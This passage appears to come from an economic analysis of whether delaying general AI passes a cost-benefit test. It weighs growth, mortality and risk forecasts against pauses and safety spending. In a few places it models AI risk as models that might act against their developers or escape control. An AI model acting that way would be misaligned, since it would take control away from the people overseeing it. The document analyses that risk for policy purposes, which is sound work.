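AI researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people also moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio. The 2024 median for when machines could automate every occupation was 2098, and AI Impacts does not know why the two answers are 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues describe an even larger effect of wording in an FRI experiment. College graduates who saw examples of the odds of very unlikely events gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower than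 those who did not.

### Why the groups have not converged

The 22 people in FRI's collaboration spent weeks discussing each other's reasons, and neither group moved much toward the other. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. FRI expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

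Results so far have not favoured either side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better on the 2025 questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups can keep their views after seeing the same year of progress, because they disagree mainly about what happens after AI becomes much more capable.

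In FRI's 2026 panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of the world's population. A year without a disaster is little evidence either way.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and there is little evidence about their accuracy over many decades. Experts know the technology better, but people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers. I don't think either group's record is good enough to justify ignoring the other, so a calculation should use a risk estimate from each.

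### The initial risk as a ceiling

As earlier tables showed, a delay fails the test if its break-even risk reduction is higher than the initial risk, so a low forecast limits what any delay can be worth. If a superforecaster treats 0.38 percent as the risk from launching now, a delay can be worth at most 0.0038 × 240, or about 0.9 years of consumption per person. For a sceptic who uses 0.12 percent, the limit is about 0.3 years. These figures are the author's calculations and leave out the benefit of facing the risk later, which is tiny when the risk is this low.

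The one-year delay at Sytsma's median cost breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points. The sceptic should reject it even if it would remove all the risk. The superforecaster should accept it only if a year of safety work would remove two thirds of the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, removing a fortieth of it would be enough, even without counting the benefit of facing the risk later.

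None of the surveys gives the share of the risk that a delay would remove, which the comparison also needs. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones treats the initial risk and the share of it that spending could eliminate as separate inputs. He sets the risk at 1 percent and the share at one half, and tests shares across the full range from zero to one.

Someone can think the risk is high without thinking that a delay would help. AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34 percent chose faster, 34 percent slower and 29 percent the current speed, although half of the sample gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment.

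In FRI's two scenarios, the median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 is eight points lower if progress is slow, but that difference may not show how much a deliberate delay would reduce the risk. Progress could be slow because AI turned out to be hard to build, rather than because developers held back a system they could build and used the time to make it safer. General AI might also arrive in the 2040s in the slow scenario, bringing part of the risk with it. The eight points are also for a disaster that kills at least a tenth of people, which may be far less bad than extinction.

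*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* estimates the effect of a delay, starting from the AI Futures Project's risk estimate of 75 percent. Under one policy it considers, a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path up to a year late. This lowers the risk to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The 8 percent assumes safety research just fast enough for the policy to meet its limits on risk and delay, and nobody knows whether real research would be that fast.

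The size of the effect also depends on the initial risk. The one-month pause described earlier removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard. If the initial risk is 75 percent, which corresponds to a hazard of 1.386, the pause lowers it by about 3.1 percentage points. If the initial risk were 10 percent and the pause removed the same proportion of the hazard, the risk would fall by about 0.8 percentage points (author's arithmetic, converting a hazard of H into a risk of 1 − e^(−H)).

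## What does the break-even figure come to across the published ranges?

Across the published forecasts, the break-even risk reduction runs from about 0.002 percentage points to about 20. The lowest figure is for a one-year delay if general AI would raise output by 1 percent, and the highest is for a ten-year delay if it would bring growth of 30 percent a year. Even most sceptics put the risk above the lower figure, but the higher figure exceeds most of the estimates in the last section. Figures below without a credited source are the author's arithmetic.

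### Thresholds for four growth forecasts

The table uses four forecasts from the earlier list. A 1 percent rise in output is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and 7 percent is Goldman Sachs's forecast for the world. Jones uses growth of 10 percent a year, which is also the bottom of Amodei's range. Growth of 30 percent a year is the benchmark for an economic explosion. Ordinary growth is 2 percent, so the last two cases add 8 and 28 percentage points a year. The calculation assumes that narrow tools supply half of each gain, and it covers 40 years without discounting.

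The two fast cases have three rows each. The first row is the lost income divided by 240. The second is the lost income divided by the value of 40 years of life at the higher incomes, which is 304 years of today's consumption with 10 percent growth and 464 with 30 percent. The third is calculated like the second, but with a curvature (γ) of 2. All the rows are in percentage points.

| What general AI would do | Method | 1-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay |
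| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise output by 1% | simple | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Raise output by 7% | simple | 0.015 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Bring 10% growth | simple | 0.7 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| | life valued at higher income | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| | γ = 2 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Bring 30% growth | simple | 2.3 | 10.9 | 20.4 |
| | life valued at higher income | 1.2 | 5.7 | 10.6 |
| | γ = 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
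| End all deaths | death-rate bar | 0.76 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Give each dying person ten more years | death-rate bar | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.9 |

With 30 percent growth, a ten-year delay leaves people with a quarter of the income they would otherwise have had. Valuing lives at the higher incomes halves the break-even figure with 30 percent growth, but lowers it by only about a fifth with 10 percent growth.

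At γ = 2, a ten-year delay has a lower threshold with 30 percent growth than with 10 percent because narrow tools supply half of the gain. If they can add 14 points a year on their own, incomes quadruple during the delay, and people have little left to gain from general AI. It is hard to believe that narrow tools could add that much. If the share forgone is 0.95, as in Sytsma's simulations, the two thresholds at γ = 2 are almost equal, at 3.3 and 3.2 points. With log utility (γ = 1) and lives valued at the higher incomes, they rise to 8.8 and 20 points.

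The table also assumes that everyone shares equally in the gains. According to Karger and colleagues, productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year after general AI arrives in a 2024 model by the economist Anton Korinek, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. If growth is 10 percent but the luckiest tenth of people receive all of the extra income, the average loss from a ten-year delay falls from 14 years of consumption to about 2, because nine people in ten lose nothing and the tenth is already rich. The threshold falls from 4.6 points to 0.8. So people who expect general AI to enrich only a few should accept a delay more readily than people who expect the same growth to reach everyone.

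GDP also leaves out things people value but hardly pay for. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June and July 2026 survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert thought that American chatbot users would need about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. The forecast for 2030 is $1,500 a month if AI progress is rapid. If a one-year delay means missing half of that increase, each user loses about $6,300. This adds 0.07 points to the threshold, more than four times the income threshold for a 7 percent rise in output.

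I would not add that figure to the table, because a minority of heavy users pull the average up and people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In experiments in 2019, people valued search engines at about $17,500 a year, far more than most of them would pay. Still, a calculation based on a tiny rise in GDP probably understates what users would lose.

### When do deaths matter more than income?

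The two death rows cover a separate loss, so the full break-even figure is the sum of an income row and one death row. With 10 percent growth and γ = 2, a one-year delay must cut the risk by 0.18 points to make up for lost income. If general AI would also end all deaths, the delay must cut the risk by about 0.94 points in total.

If general AI would end all deaths, the lives lost to delay outweigh the lost income in every row except 30 percent growth with log utility. With γ at 2, they outweigh it for any growth forecast, because the income lost to a year's delay is worth at most one year of consumption, or 0.42 points, however rich general AI would make people. Deaths add 0.76 points per year of delay, multiplied by the share of deaths that only general AI could prevent. They outweigh any income gain once that share passes 55 percent, or 28 percent if γ is 3.

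Forecasters expect much less from medicine. In the same survey, the median expert forecast an American life expectancy of 95 years in 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. If the whole world gains those ten extra years, the last row of the table applies. The experts also expected rapid progress to bring growth of 5 percent a year in advanced economies in 2050, compared with a recent trend of 2 percent. Losing half of those three extra points for a year gives an income threshold of about 0.22 points with log utility and 0.13 with γ at 2. On these forecasts, deaths and income matter about equally.

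The experts' forecast for tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria gives a smaller effect. They expected the three diseases to kill 500,000 people a year in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, a difference of 0.014 percent of today's population for each year of delay. Many respondents doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much soon, because poverty and weak health systems cause most of these deaths. If they are right, general AI would save these lives mainly by making poor countries richer, and respondents expected rapid progress to add less growth in developing countries than in rich ones.

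### What share of the risk must a delay remove?

Each figure in the next table is a threshold divided by one of the initial risks from the last section. Those risks come from the tournament superforecasters (0.4 percent), the surveyed AI researchers (5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024), the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration (20 percent) and the AI Futures Project's worked example (75 percent). The two numbers in each cell are for delays of one and ten years. The fast-growth rows without a γ use the corrected thresholds.

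| What general AI would do | 0.4% risk | 5% | 10% | 20% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise output by 1% | 0.5% / 5% | 0.04% / 0.4% | 0.02% / 0.2% | 0.01% / 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Raise output by 7% | 4% / 36% | 0.3% / 3% | 0.1% / 1.5% | 0.1% / 0.7% | 0.02% / 0.2% |
| Bring 10% growth | impossible | 10% / 92% | 5% / 46% | 3% / 23% | 0.7% / 6% |
| Bring 10% growth, γ = 2 | 44% / impossible | 4% / 29% | 2% / 14% | 1% / 7% | 0.2% / 2% |
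| Bring 30% growth | impossible | 24% / impossible | 12% / impossible | 6% / 53% | 2% / 14% |
| Bring 30% growth, γ = 2 | 42% / impossible | 3% / 19% | 2% / 10% | 1% / 5% | 0.2% / 1% |
| End all deaths | impossible | 15% / impossible | 8% / 76% | 4% / 38% | 1% / 10% |

One-year delays are impossible to justify only in the 0.4 percent risk column. Under every growth forecast, if the initial risk is 5 percent or more, they have to remove at most a quarter of it to break even. Ten-year delays are harder to justify. With 30 percent growth and log utility, they can break even only if the initial risk is above 10.6 percent.

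The table leaves out the credit for facing the risk later, so its shares may be too strict at the higher risks. With the credit, a ten-year delay needs no reduction in risk once the initial risk passes 18 percent with 10 percent growth, or 42 percent with 30 percent growth. At γ = 2, these thresholds fall to 6 and 4 percent. So at a risk of 75 percent, the delay is worthwhile in every income row even without any progress on safety. The credit has less effect on the deaths row. In Bostrom's undiscounted model with the actual death rate, it lowers the one-year threshold only from 0.76 to 0.54 points at a 20 percent risk.

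The safety-first policy in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which delays development by at most a year, removes 89 percent of a 75 percent risk. To break even, a one-year delay needs to remove at most 2 percent of the risk. Even if the loss of control in that paper were a tenth as bad as extinction, the delay would need to remove at most 16 percent.

The comparison depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger. The paper's scenario assumes that when a lab puts all its computing power into safety research, the danger from a given model halves every 2.9 months, a rate fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as that, no policy can meet both of the paper's limits, a cap on monthly risk and a delay of at most a year. The break-even test is much easier to pass, because research a tenth as productive as the scenario assumes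 could still remove more than 2 percent of a 75 percent risk.

### Which inputs matter most?

The next table ranks the inputs by changing one at a time across its published range. The starting case is a ten-year delay with 10 percent growth, which has a simple threshold of 5.8 points.

| Input | Range | Break-even figure, in points | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on future people | none, to a billion years at full weight if the delayed economy catches up | 5.8 to 0.0000002 | 25 million |
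| AI's effect on growth | output 1% higher, to 30% growth | 0.02 to 20 | 1,000 |
| Growth after the delay | catches up at once, to keeps only half the extra growth | 0.8 to 13 | 16 |
| Curvature (γ) | 3 to 0.83 | 0.7 to 7.7 | 11 |
| Size of the catastrophe | kills everyone, to kills one in ten | 5.8 to 58 | 10 |
| Value of a life | $15 million to $5 million | 3.9 to 11.7 | 3 |
| Deaths during the delay | none, to all preventable | 5.8 to 13.4 | 2.3 |
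| Share forgone | 0.5 to 0.95 | 5.8 to 11.1 | 1.9 |
| Discount rate | 2% to 0%, with the value of life fixed | 3.8 to 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Other dangers that general AI would end | none, to about 5% by 2100 | 5.8 to 6.5 | 1.1 |

The last row uses the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 risk survey. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gives a 15 percent chance that at some point this century a catastrophe of any kind kills more than a tenth of people within five years, and a 10 percent chance of one caused by AI. That leaves about 5 points for wars, pandemics and everything else. If general AI would remove all of this non-AI risk, each year of delay adds roughly 0.07 points to the threshold. These forecasts suggest that prolonging other dangers is a small drawback of delay.

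The growth range shrinks if it includes only forecasts about general AI. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected rapid progress to add about one point to annual growth, which gives a ten-year threshold of 0.7 points. The threshold at 30 percent growth is 28 times as high, which is still a wider range than for any other input except the weight on future people.

The ranking also depends on the starting point. At γ = 2, raising growth from 10 percent to 30 percent barely changes the ten-year threshold, but adding deaths that only general AI could prevent raises it from 1.4 points to about 9. Someone who thinks extra income loses value quickly as people get richer should therefore focus less on growth forecasts and more on what general AI would do for medicine, while the reverse holds for someone who accepts log utility.

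The table omits the initial risk, which is not in the simple formula. Published estimates of that risk run from 0.12 percent, among the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, to 75 percent, so the share of it that a delay has to remove to break even varies by a factor of about 600. Only the growth forecast and the weight on future people have a larger effect on whether a delay breaks even.

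Jones varied the inputs in a similar way in the 2025 paper on safety spending. In the base case, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. That falls to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, and rises to 20.8 percent if it can remove four fifths. Halving or doubling the initial risk gives 8.3 or 23.2 percent, and a value of life of $5 million or $15 million gives 8.3 or 20.2 percent. Of the three inputs, the removable share lowers the figure most and has the least evidence behind it. The same problem applies to a delay, because researchers can estimate the break-even figure but can only guess how much risk the extra time would remove.

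Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. In a third of them, the best choice was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was low or safety spending achieved little. The paper keeps growth outside the model, so it doesn't test the input that affects the break-even figure most.

### Why must growth and risk come from the same forecast?

The tables above let a reader combine any growth forecast with any risk, but many combinations are implausible because, as Jones points out, the most productive AI is probably also the most dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* represents this link with a single measure of capability. Higher capability improves the services customers receive but also increases the danger, because a more capable model is better at escaping control.

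In two 2026 surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute presented the same slow and rapid scenarios to members of one panel. The median expert expects rapid progress to bring both faster growth and a higher risk of catastrophe.

An example shows why the pairing matters. Suppose general AI has an 80 percent chance of being modest, raising output by 7 percent with a 0.1 percent risk of killing everyone, and a 20 percent chance of being powerful, bringing 10 percent growth with a 20 percent risk. A ten-year delay forgoes half of the gain. Costs and losses in the table are in years of consumption per person, with log utility and without the credit for facing the risk later.

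| Assumption | Cost of delay | Initial risk | Expected loss from launching now | Share of risk the delay must remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest AI | 0.35 | 0.1% | 0.24 | impossible |
| Powerful AI | 14 | 20% | 61 | 23% |
| 80% modest, 20% powerful | 3.1 | 4.1% | 12.4 | 25% |
| Modest growth with the high risk | 0.35 | 20% | 48 | 0.7% |
| Fast growth with the low risk | 14 | 0.1% | 0.30 | impossible |

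The third row combines the two worlds correctly. Its cost is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 14, or 3.1 years of consumption, and its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 61, or 12.4. Dividing the cost by the expected loss gives a break-even risk reduction of 25 percent. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends on the evidence about safety research. Ten years of work that halved the risk would justify the delay, but a reduction of a tenth would not.

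The last two rows combine inputs from different worlds, and the choice of inputs decides the answer whatever the evidence on safety research. Someone who takes the modest growth forecast and the high risk will approve of the delay even if researchers achieve almost nothing, because removing less than a hundredth of the danger is enough. Someone who takes the fast growth and the low risk will reject it even if research removes all the danger.

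Averaging the growth cases and the risks separately causes less error than mixing them. Using the average risk of 4.1 percent, multiplied by 240, raises the share of the risk that the delay has to remove from 25 to 31 percent. The error is small because both averages still weight the powerful world correctly. That world accounts for 91 percent of the expected cost and 98 percent of the expected loss, although it has only a one-in-five chance of happening. The modest world barely affects the answer, so more precise estimates of what today's tools add to GDP would not help much.

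Other assumptions can still change the 25 percent break-even figure substantially. At γ = 2 it falls to 9 percent. With log utility and the credit for facing the risk later, it falls to about zero, since living through ten safe years before a 20 percent risk is worth nearly as much as the lost income. If powerful AI would also end all deaths, the figure without the credit rises to 62 percent. Assumed medical benefits should also be matched to the growth assumption, because an AI that cures ageing is unlikely to raise output by only 7 percent.

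Real forecasts are less neatly divided than the example. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. Suppose rapid progress brings the Forecasting Research Institute's 5 percent growth and 10 percent risk, and every other outcome raises output by 7 percent and carries the Institute's 2 percent risk for slow progress. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a ten-year delay has to remove about 13 percent of the risk to break even. More than half of the expected loss comes from the slower outcomes, because forecasters still see some danger there.

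However, the catastrophes the institute counts need not kill everyone. If a catastrophe would kill only a tenth of people, the delay would not break even, even if it removed all of the risk. If one catastrophe in five would kill everyone and the rest would kill a tenth, the delay would have to remove 47 percent of the risk to break even. The calculation also combines answers from two different groups of people, so it is only a rough guide.

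Groups of forecasters show the same pattern, with the group that expects more growth also expecting more danger. In Karger and colleagues' survey, rapid progress adds 1.5 points to the superforecasters' forecast of growth in the late 2040s and 2.3 points to the AI experts'. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent and AI experts put it at 3 percent. On the superforecasters' numbers, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by 1.1 points to break even, which is more than the entire risk they forecast. On the AI experts' numbers, it would have to cut the risk by 1.7 points, or 56 percent of the total. Different people took part in the two studies, and both groups' risk figures would be higher for an actual launch.

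Someone could still have good reasons to expect both fast growth and low risk, though the pairing is unusual. Both could happen if AI systems that can do all human work turn out to be easy to control. A person who believes this should defend that claim about control, since their conclusion about delay depends on it.

High risk could also come with modest growth. The 2025 paper by Jones describes a data centre full of expert biochemists designing a virus ten times deadlier than smallpox. An AI that good at one science might hardly raise GDP, and the weak links that hold back output might not hold back a virus. But an AI built for biology is narrow AI, which people would keep using during the delay. Delaying general AI would not remove that danger, so this calculation should leave it out of the initial risk.

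Growth forecasts can also already include some of the risk of catastrophe. The cost of a delay depends on growth without a catastrophe, but some economists told Karger and colleagues that extinction, social collapse or war could reduce growth if AI progress is rapid. The economists' 3.5 percent forecasts may therefore be slightly too low for this calculation. The effect on a median is small. If an economist gives a 10 percent chance of collapse, the median of all outcomes is the 44th percentile of the outcomes without a collapse, rather than the 50th.

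## Is delay the best choice once it passes the test?

A delay that passes the break-even test is better than launching general AI now, but it may not be the best option. A shorter delay might achieve almost as much. Spending on safety research might reduce the risk as much at lower cost. A pause in which nobody learns anything can even raise the risk. Figures in this section without a credited source are the author's arithmetic.

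### How long should a delay last?

Suppose the initial risk is 10 percent, and each year of safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Suppose also that each year of delay costs 0.6 years of consumption, Sytsma's median estimate. That cost raises the break-even risk reduction by 0.25 percentage points per year of delay. The table compares delays of different lengths. All columns after the first are in percentage points.

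| Delay | Risk at launch | Total fall in risk | Break-even figure | Surplus | Fall in the final year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 years | 3.3 | 6.7 | 1.25 | 5.5 | 0.82 |
| 10 years | 1.1 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 0.27 |
| 20 years | 0.1 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.03 |
| 39 years | 0.002 | 10.0 | 9.75 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |

Every delay in the table passes the test, even the 39-year delay. The best is ten years, because an eleventh year would remove 0.21 points of risk, less than the 0.25 needed to break even. The 20-year delay passes by almost five points, but its second decade removes less than one point of risk and would need to remove 2.5 to break even.

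So each extra year has to pay for itself, and society should keep waiting as long as the next year removes more risk than it costs. Let c be the cost of a year's delay in percentage points, and r the share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes. If the current risk is p, the next year removes r × p, so the time to launch is when

p = c / r

The launch point here is 0.25 / 0.2, or a risk of 1.25 percent. The initial risk affects only how long it takes to get there, about seven years from 5 percent and 13 years from 20 percent. Counting the credit for facing the risk later lowers the launch point to about 1.1 percent. If a year of research removed only 2.5 percent of the remaining risk, the launch point would be 10 percent, and someone who starts at that level would gain nothing by waiting.

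A year of delay must remove more risk to break even if general AI would bring 10 percent growth. Under the earlier assumptions, the first year must then remove about 0.66 percentage points and the tenth about 0.5. A ten-year delay still passes the test, because it removes 8.9 points and the break-even figure is 5.8, but a six-year delay leaves people better off than a ten-year one.

The same reasoning applies if humanity's long-run survival matters far more than lost income or individual deaths. Waiting then costs something only because other dangers, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might kill everyone first. Suppose safe general AI would end those dangers, and let λ be the chance each year that one of them causes extinction. Humanity reaches a safe future only if it survives both the wait and the launch, so another year helps if the risk from AI falls by more than λ × (1 −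 p). If research removes a share r of the risk each year, the time to launch is when

p = λ / (λ + r)

If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk a year and research removes 10 percent of the AI risk a year, humanity should launch when the AI risk reaches about 1 percent. If the other dangers carry a 1 percent risk a year, it should launch at about 9 percent.

Governments may therefore disagree about when to launch. A government that expects a war to destroy its own country faces a larger λ than humanity does, and might launch at a 9 percent risk when everyone else would be better off waiting for 1 percent. Publishing a safety technique that cut the risk from 15 percent to 8 percent might then lead the threatened government to launch at once. That would be a bad outcome if a more patient developer would otherwise have launched first, at a much lower risk.

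This version of the rule also implies that humanity should always launch eventually, however dangerous general AI remains, because one of the other dangers is certain to strike in the end. This assumes that the years before launch have no value. In the earlier example with γ = 2, which does value those years, never launching was better than launching at a 10 percent risk.

Checking one year at a time can also end a delay too early. Suppose researchers need three years to build good tests, and the risk falls by only 0.1 points in each of those years but by 3 points in the fourth. If each year of delay must reduce the risk by 0.25 points to break even, a planner who considered only the first year would launch immediately. But the full four-year delay reduces the risk by 3.3 points and needs only 1 point to break even.

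The coding error mentioned earlier, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *The AI Dilemma*, was of this kind. The program searched for the best pause only among lengths close to its starting point, so it missed some cases in which a longer pause would have been better. *The AI Dilemma* also cautions that a pause alone is unlikely to make AI safer and would need to come with investment in safety research.

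### Can a pause make things worse?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* helps explain why a pause without research can do harm. It separates two kinds of danger. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It builds up every month because a model that might act against its developers gets more chances to do so. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes.

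Slowing down adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Suppose a lab takes 18 months to reach its goal, and state and step hazard each add up to 0.05 over that time. The total of 0.1 corresponds to a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. If the lab takes 36 months and learns nothing about safety in the extra time, the state hazard doubles to 0.1, the total rises to 0.15, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 13.9 percent.

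The paper gives larger effects for some proposed policies. One would limit capability research to 7.7 percent of a lab's computing power, which delays the end of the takeoff by a year. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another would make labs do their research with models that are 21 months old. This slows progress most near the end of the takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous, and raises the risk by 16.8 points on the same assumption.

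A complete pause can lower the risk of catastrophe even if nobody learns anything during it, provided computing power keeps growing. In the paper's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. A lab that stops for a year at the start of the takeoff has four times the computing power when it resumes, so it moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster and finishes about five months late rather than twelve. The year of waiting adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the early model is fairly safe, while the faster finish removes 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points from 75 percent. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model in use during it is too dangerous.

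If the initial risk were 10 percent and everything else stayed in proportion, the early pause would cut it by about 1.2 percentage points. That is well above the break-even figure of 0.25 points for a one-year delay at Sytsma's median cost. But this estimate assumes that a rapid advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. Kokotajlo fears unused computing power because he believes rapid advances are more dangerous. If he is right, the rapid advance after the pause could add more risk than the pause removes. The benefit would also shrink if investors stopped building data centres during the pause.

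Pauses work much better in the scenario where safety research is productive. The two-stage policy described earlier, a year of pure safety research followed by the original development path, lowers the risk from 75 percent to 8 percent. Because of the same growth in computing power, the lab can follow its old path after the first year with 12.5 percent of its chips instead of 50 percent, and it uses the rest for safety.

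Customers get nothing until the takeoff ends in month 30, so they lose all the value of the first two years of AI services. The five-year loss is only 13 percent because most of the value comes after the takeoff, when the services are far better and more plentiful.

The paper does not convert lost services into a cost comparable with the risk. As a generous upper estimate, suppose that for five years AI services are worth as much as everything people consume today. Losing 13 percent of them would cost 0.65 years of consumption, and the break-even risk reduction would be 0.27 points, while the policy reduces the risk by 67 points. The estimate leaves out the growth that the rest of the economy loses when general AI arrives a year late, and that loss could be much larger.

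The two-stage policy passes the test easily, but that does not make it the best policy. If safety research works as well as the scenario's central case assumes, the two-stage policy leaves a risk of only 2 percent. A less restrictive version has 7.5 months of pure safety research, then leaves customers with 39 percent of the computing power while development resumes. It gives up 4.1 percent of five years of services and leaves a risk of 8 percent. The two-stage policy gives up a further 9 percent of those services to lower the risk by about six more points. On the generous estimate above, the extra services are worth 0.45 years of consumption, which a risk reduction of only 0.19 points would justify.

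The timing of a pause also matters. In the scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research at the start of the takeoff lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. Bostrom, by contrast, would pause just before release. In the scenario, waiting becomes clearly worthwhile only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learned on the early models stops being useful. The best time to pause is then month 9, which leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

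All these results start from judgments by the AI Futures Project, including an estimate that strict safety rules could lower the 75 percent risk to about 40 percent. The paper treats those rules as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the risk to 40 percent. The scenario therefore cannot serve as evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk by 35 points, because that reduction was an input. It is more useful for comparing policies that share the same assumptions. The assumption about productivity also affects how much a regulator must give up to meet the promised limits on danger and delay. A regulator who is sure that safety research works at least as well as in the central case gives up 4.1 percent of five years of services, but one who must allow for research 31 percent less productive gives up 13 percent.

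### Waiting to find out how dangerous AI is

A delay can also be worthwhile if it only reveals how dangerous general AI is. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that general AI is of a kind that would kill everyone with 50 percent probability, and otherwise it is safe. Launching it now would then carry a 10 percent risk of killing everyone. If a year of testing would show which kind it is without making it safer, people would launch the safe kind and give up on the dangerous one.

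In the earlier model with γ = 2 and a singularity, launching now was worth 315 years of consumption and never launching was worth 325. Testing for a year and launching only if the AI is safe is worth 344. A test that missed half of the dangerous cases would still give about 329. The delay loses less than one year of consumption, so information this good is worth far more than the wait. The basic formula slightly overstates the gain because it leaves out the income people forgo in the one case in five where they never launch.

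Economists call this learning by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast society should adopt a technology while it learns about the harms. In Jones's summary, they find that delaying adoption can be best when a transformative technology has large benefits and large, irreversible costs. Waiting leaves society free to adopt the technology later, while adopting it early risks harm that cannot be undone.

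Some harms become visible only when people use a technology on a large scale. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that is either good or bad for society. A company decides how far to scale it up in each period and cannot undo what it has already done. The company learns both by scaling up, which risks spreading a dangerous technology, and by waiting, which postpones the gains. It may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about harm to others or keep an unusually large share of the gains.

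They prove that the regulator's best policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as new evidence arrives. It is best in that it gives society the highest guaranteed benefit, whatever the company privately learns and however its interests differ within the model. The regulator does at least as well as it would if it controlled the technology itself using only what it knows.

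A company that moves more slowly than the limit does so because it has learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping, and in both cases its caution also protects society. Among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, at least if the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

A fixed ten-year delay does not change in response to new evidence. If tests showed after three years that general AI was safe, the remaining seven years would be wasted, and if tests in year ten showed that it was unsafe, the delay would end when it should continue. An adaptive speed limit on AI development, adjusted as evidence comes in, avoids both mistakes. It also suits a world that keeps using narrow AI, because it could allow more capable systems step by step, based on evidence from weaker ones.

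Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the result still holds if developing safeguards can turn the technology from bad to good, but does so more slowly once the technology is in large-scale use. Safety research can therefore be part of the reason for the limit.

The theorem doesn't specify how fast the limit should be, and its assumptions exclude some of the cases people worry about most. It assumes the company always loses something when society is harmed, though perhaps much less than everyone else, so it doesn't cover a developer that profits from a technology that harms society. It also assumes the regulator can observe how far the company has scaled up. That may be feasible for a data centre, but a lab could probably hide improvements in its methods. Finally, adaptive limits are useful only if evidence arrives before the harm, and small-scale tests would reveal little if the first sign of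 danger were a system escaping control.

### Could money buy the same safety?

Delaying general AI is one way to make it safer, but people could also spend money on safety, for example by hiring researchers or building tools for testing AI. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that AI will be developed and calculates the best amount to spend on reducing its danger. His model resembles one that he and two colleagues used to calculate what Americans would pay to avoid deaths from Covid-19.

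In the base case, society spends a share of its income on safety for ten years and then faces a single risk of extinction. If it survives, it goes back to consuming everything it earns. The risk that remains after spending is

δ₀ × (1 − φ) + δ₀ × φ × (1 − ξ)ᶻ

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share that money can remove, ξ is the fraction of this removable share that the first full year of GDP would eliminate, and z is total spending in years of GDP. Jones sets δ₀ to 1 percent and both φ and ξ to one half. Spending a year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and a second year's GDP would lower it to about 0.63 percent. No amount of money gets it below 0.5 percent.

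In the base case, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across Jones's simulations with random inputs, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year and is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. The average rises to 18.4 percent when Jones gives weight to a future population as large as today's. It is 20.7 percent if the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent rather than 2 percent.

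These amounts look too high for the risks that Jones assumes. He estimates that people would pay at most 60 percent of one year's GDP to remove all the risk that money can remove. But spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years comes to 158 percent of a year's GDP, and it removes only two thirds of that risk. The mismatch appears to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as if it were one year's.

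If the cost is counted in every year, society should spend nothing in the base case. The first dollar buys about 83 cents' worth of safety at the value of 240 years of consumption used here, and about 42 cents' worth at Jones's own, lower value. Most of the simulations would probably also give zero spending, since they assume risks of at most 2 percent.

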